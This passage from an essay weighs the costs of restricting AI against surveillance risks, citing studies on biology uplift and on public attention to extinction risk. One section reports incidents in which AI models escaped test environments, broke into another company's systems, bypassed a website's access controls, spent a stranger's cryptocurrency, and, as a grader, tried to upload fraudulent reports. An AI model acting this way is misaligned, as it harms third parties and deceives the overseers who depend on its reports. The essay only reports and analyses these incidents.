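Only some of the costs of restricting AI are concrete, though opponents often call the costs concrete and the benefits speculative. Factories would have to admit auditors on the day Plan A's chip rules took effect. But the broad monitoring that Matthew Barnett predicts would come about only if a ban lasted for decades, training became cheap, limits on research failed, and governments then chose to search people's computers instead of giving up the ban. If each step had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 13%. That is a serious risk, but it shouldn't be counted as a certain cost.

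The critics' forecast has more evidence behind it, though. Governments have often misused surveillance and expanded databases, but none of those cases involved AI. No AI system has ever escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so the evidence for that risk is limited to smaller events that might or might not be early signs.

Some of that evidence comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI then began to publish cases in which its models did things that nobody had authorised. It had published 19 by mid-October, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI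 incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

When a government website denied a model access to 24 years of hospital bed data, the model found a way around the site's access controls. Another model, which OpenAI was testing, came across someone's cryptocurrency wallet and used the money in it to finish a task. Its written reasoning includes doubt about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A third model, assigned to grade other models, tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

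These incidents show that AI systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes. The harm in the published cases was modest, however, and a model that spends somebody's cryptocurrency is far less dangerous than one that could take over a country. The number of cases also depends on how hard OpenAI looked. There was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, as the company said in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It published its own standard in September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Other companies may have had as many incidents and reported fewer.

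As remedies, OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing and began to monitor everything they do at those stages. Neither step involves watching customers. If the danger comes from what models do in a developer's laboratory, a government could require these precautions and send auditors to check them.

If the danger comes from what people do with a model, it is harder to avoid monitoring users, and much of the case for monitoring them rests on biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic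 and Google, without the usual filters for dangerous biology. The rest had only the internet. Everyone had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

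The trial is reassuring, but less so than the headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds. Judging only by the lack of a significant difference, someone who had thought it equally likely that AI doubled a beginner's odds or did nothing should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. The actual counts would push that somewhat lower.

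Other results from the trial were slightly worrying. More people with AI grew the cells (69%, compared with 55% without it), and those with AI generally got further through each task. Combining data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They also warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model.

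The trial is weak support for a rule to scan every user's messages for dangerous biology. It gives a government a stronger case for running a larger trial with current models, which would involve monitoring only volunteers.

### Who has to prove what

Alexander complains that critics of Plan A apply a double standard. He says they treat any risk from the plan, however small, as unacceptable because its benefits are speculative. But he says nobody still considers it speculative that technology companies could gain an outsized share of power. He thinks anyone who rejects the plan's solution to this should explain what they would do instead, and why it would have no drawbacks and require no regulation. He adds that the same critics said nothing when the Trump administration introduced detailed chip rules for less important reasons.

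He is right that a forecast of tyranny deserves as much scrutiny as a forecast of catastrophe. But critics only need an alternative that does better in the formula, even if it has drawbacks of its own. And people overlooked one set of chip rules, which is a reason to examine those rules more closely rather than to be more lenient with the next set.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best answer to his complaint in a footnote two years before he made it. They say the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" because people use high estimates of the danger to justify limits on freedom. Whoever wants to limit freedom must defend their estimates, including against the suspicion that they are too high. On this view a double standard is appropriate, much as a court requires more proof from the prosecution than from the defence.

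A government with wide powers needs some rule of this kind, but the principle doesn't reduce the danger, and it leaves out the people whom AI companies put at risk. If a company trains a model that has a 1% chance of killing everyone, it imposes that risk on eight billion people who never agreed to it. Inspectors can usually enter a chemical plant without its neighbours first having to prove that it will explode.

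A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence for a rule that takes away more freedom. Officials already inspect many factories on fairly weak evidence of danger, because an inspection is a small burden on the owner and none on the public. Reading private messages or banning research needs much better evidence, and so far the evidence about AI catastrophes isn't good enough for that. This standard would allow most of Plan A's chip register and its audits of developers, but not taps that can copy everybody's conversations.

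The burden of justification also falls on governments that want surveillance for reasons other than restricting AI. An agency that asks to scan chatbot messages because an AI might someday help a terrorist also wants to limit freedom because of a forecast.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think that speculation about the future also draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates risks, describes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, campaigns to prevent extinction could leave people less protected from surveillance, which is one of those present harms.

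*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for this distraction in 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to sound like the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how much they would matter.

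The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they didn't reduce concern about immediate harms in any consistent way. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

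One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many hypotheses, this just missed the usual threshold for significance. The second result was probably a fluke, because the larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

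The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about present harms. But they measured opinions just after people had read something, and the critics are at least as worried about what legislators and funders do over several years. No survey can rule out, for example, that a parliamentary committee with a limited number of hearings will spend time on superintelligence that it would otherwise have spent on police use of face recognition.

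Present harms may move the public more than warnings of catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Campaigners who mainly fear a catastrophe therefore have a reason to talk about present harms instead. But such campaigns can lead to proposals like the first version of the GUARD Act, which would have required monitoring far more people than a compute cap would.
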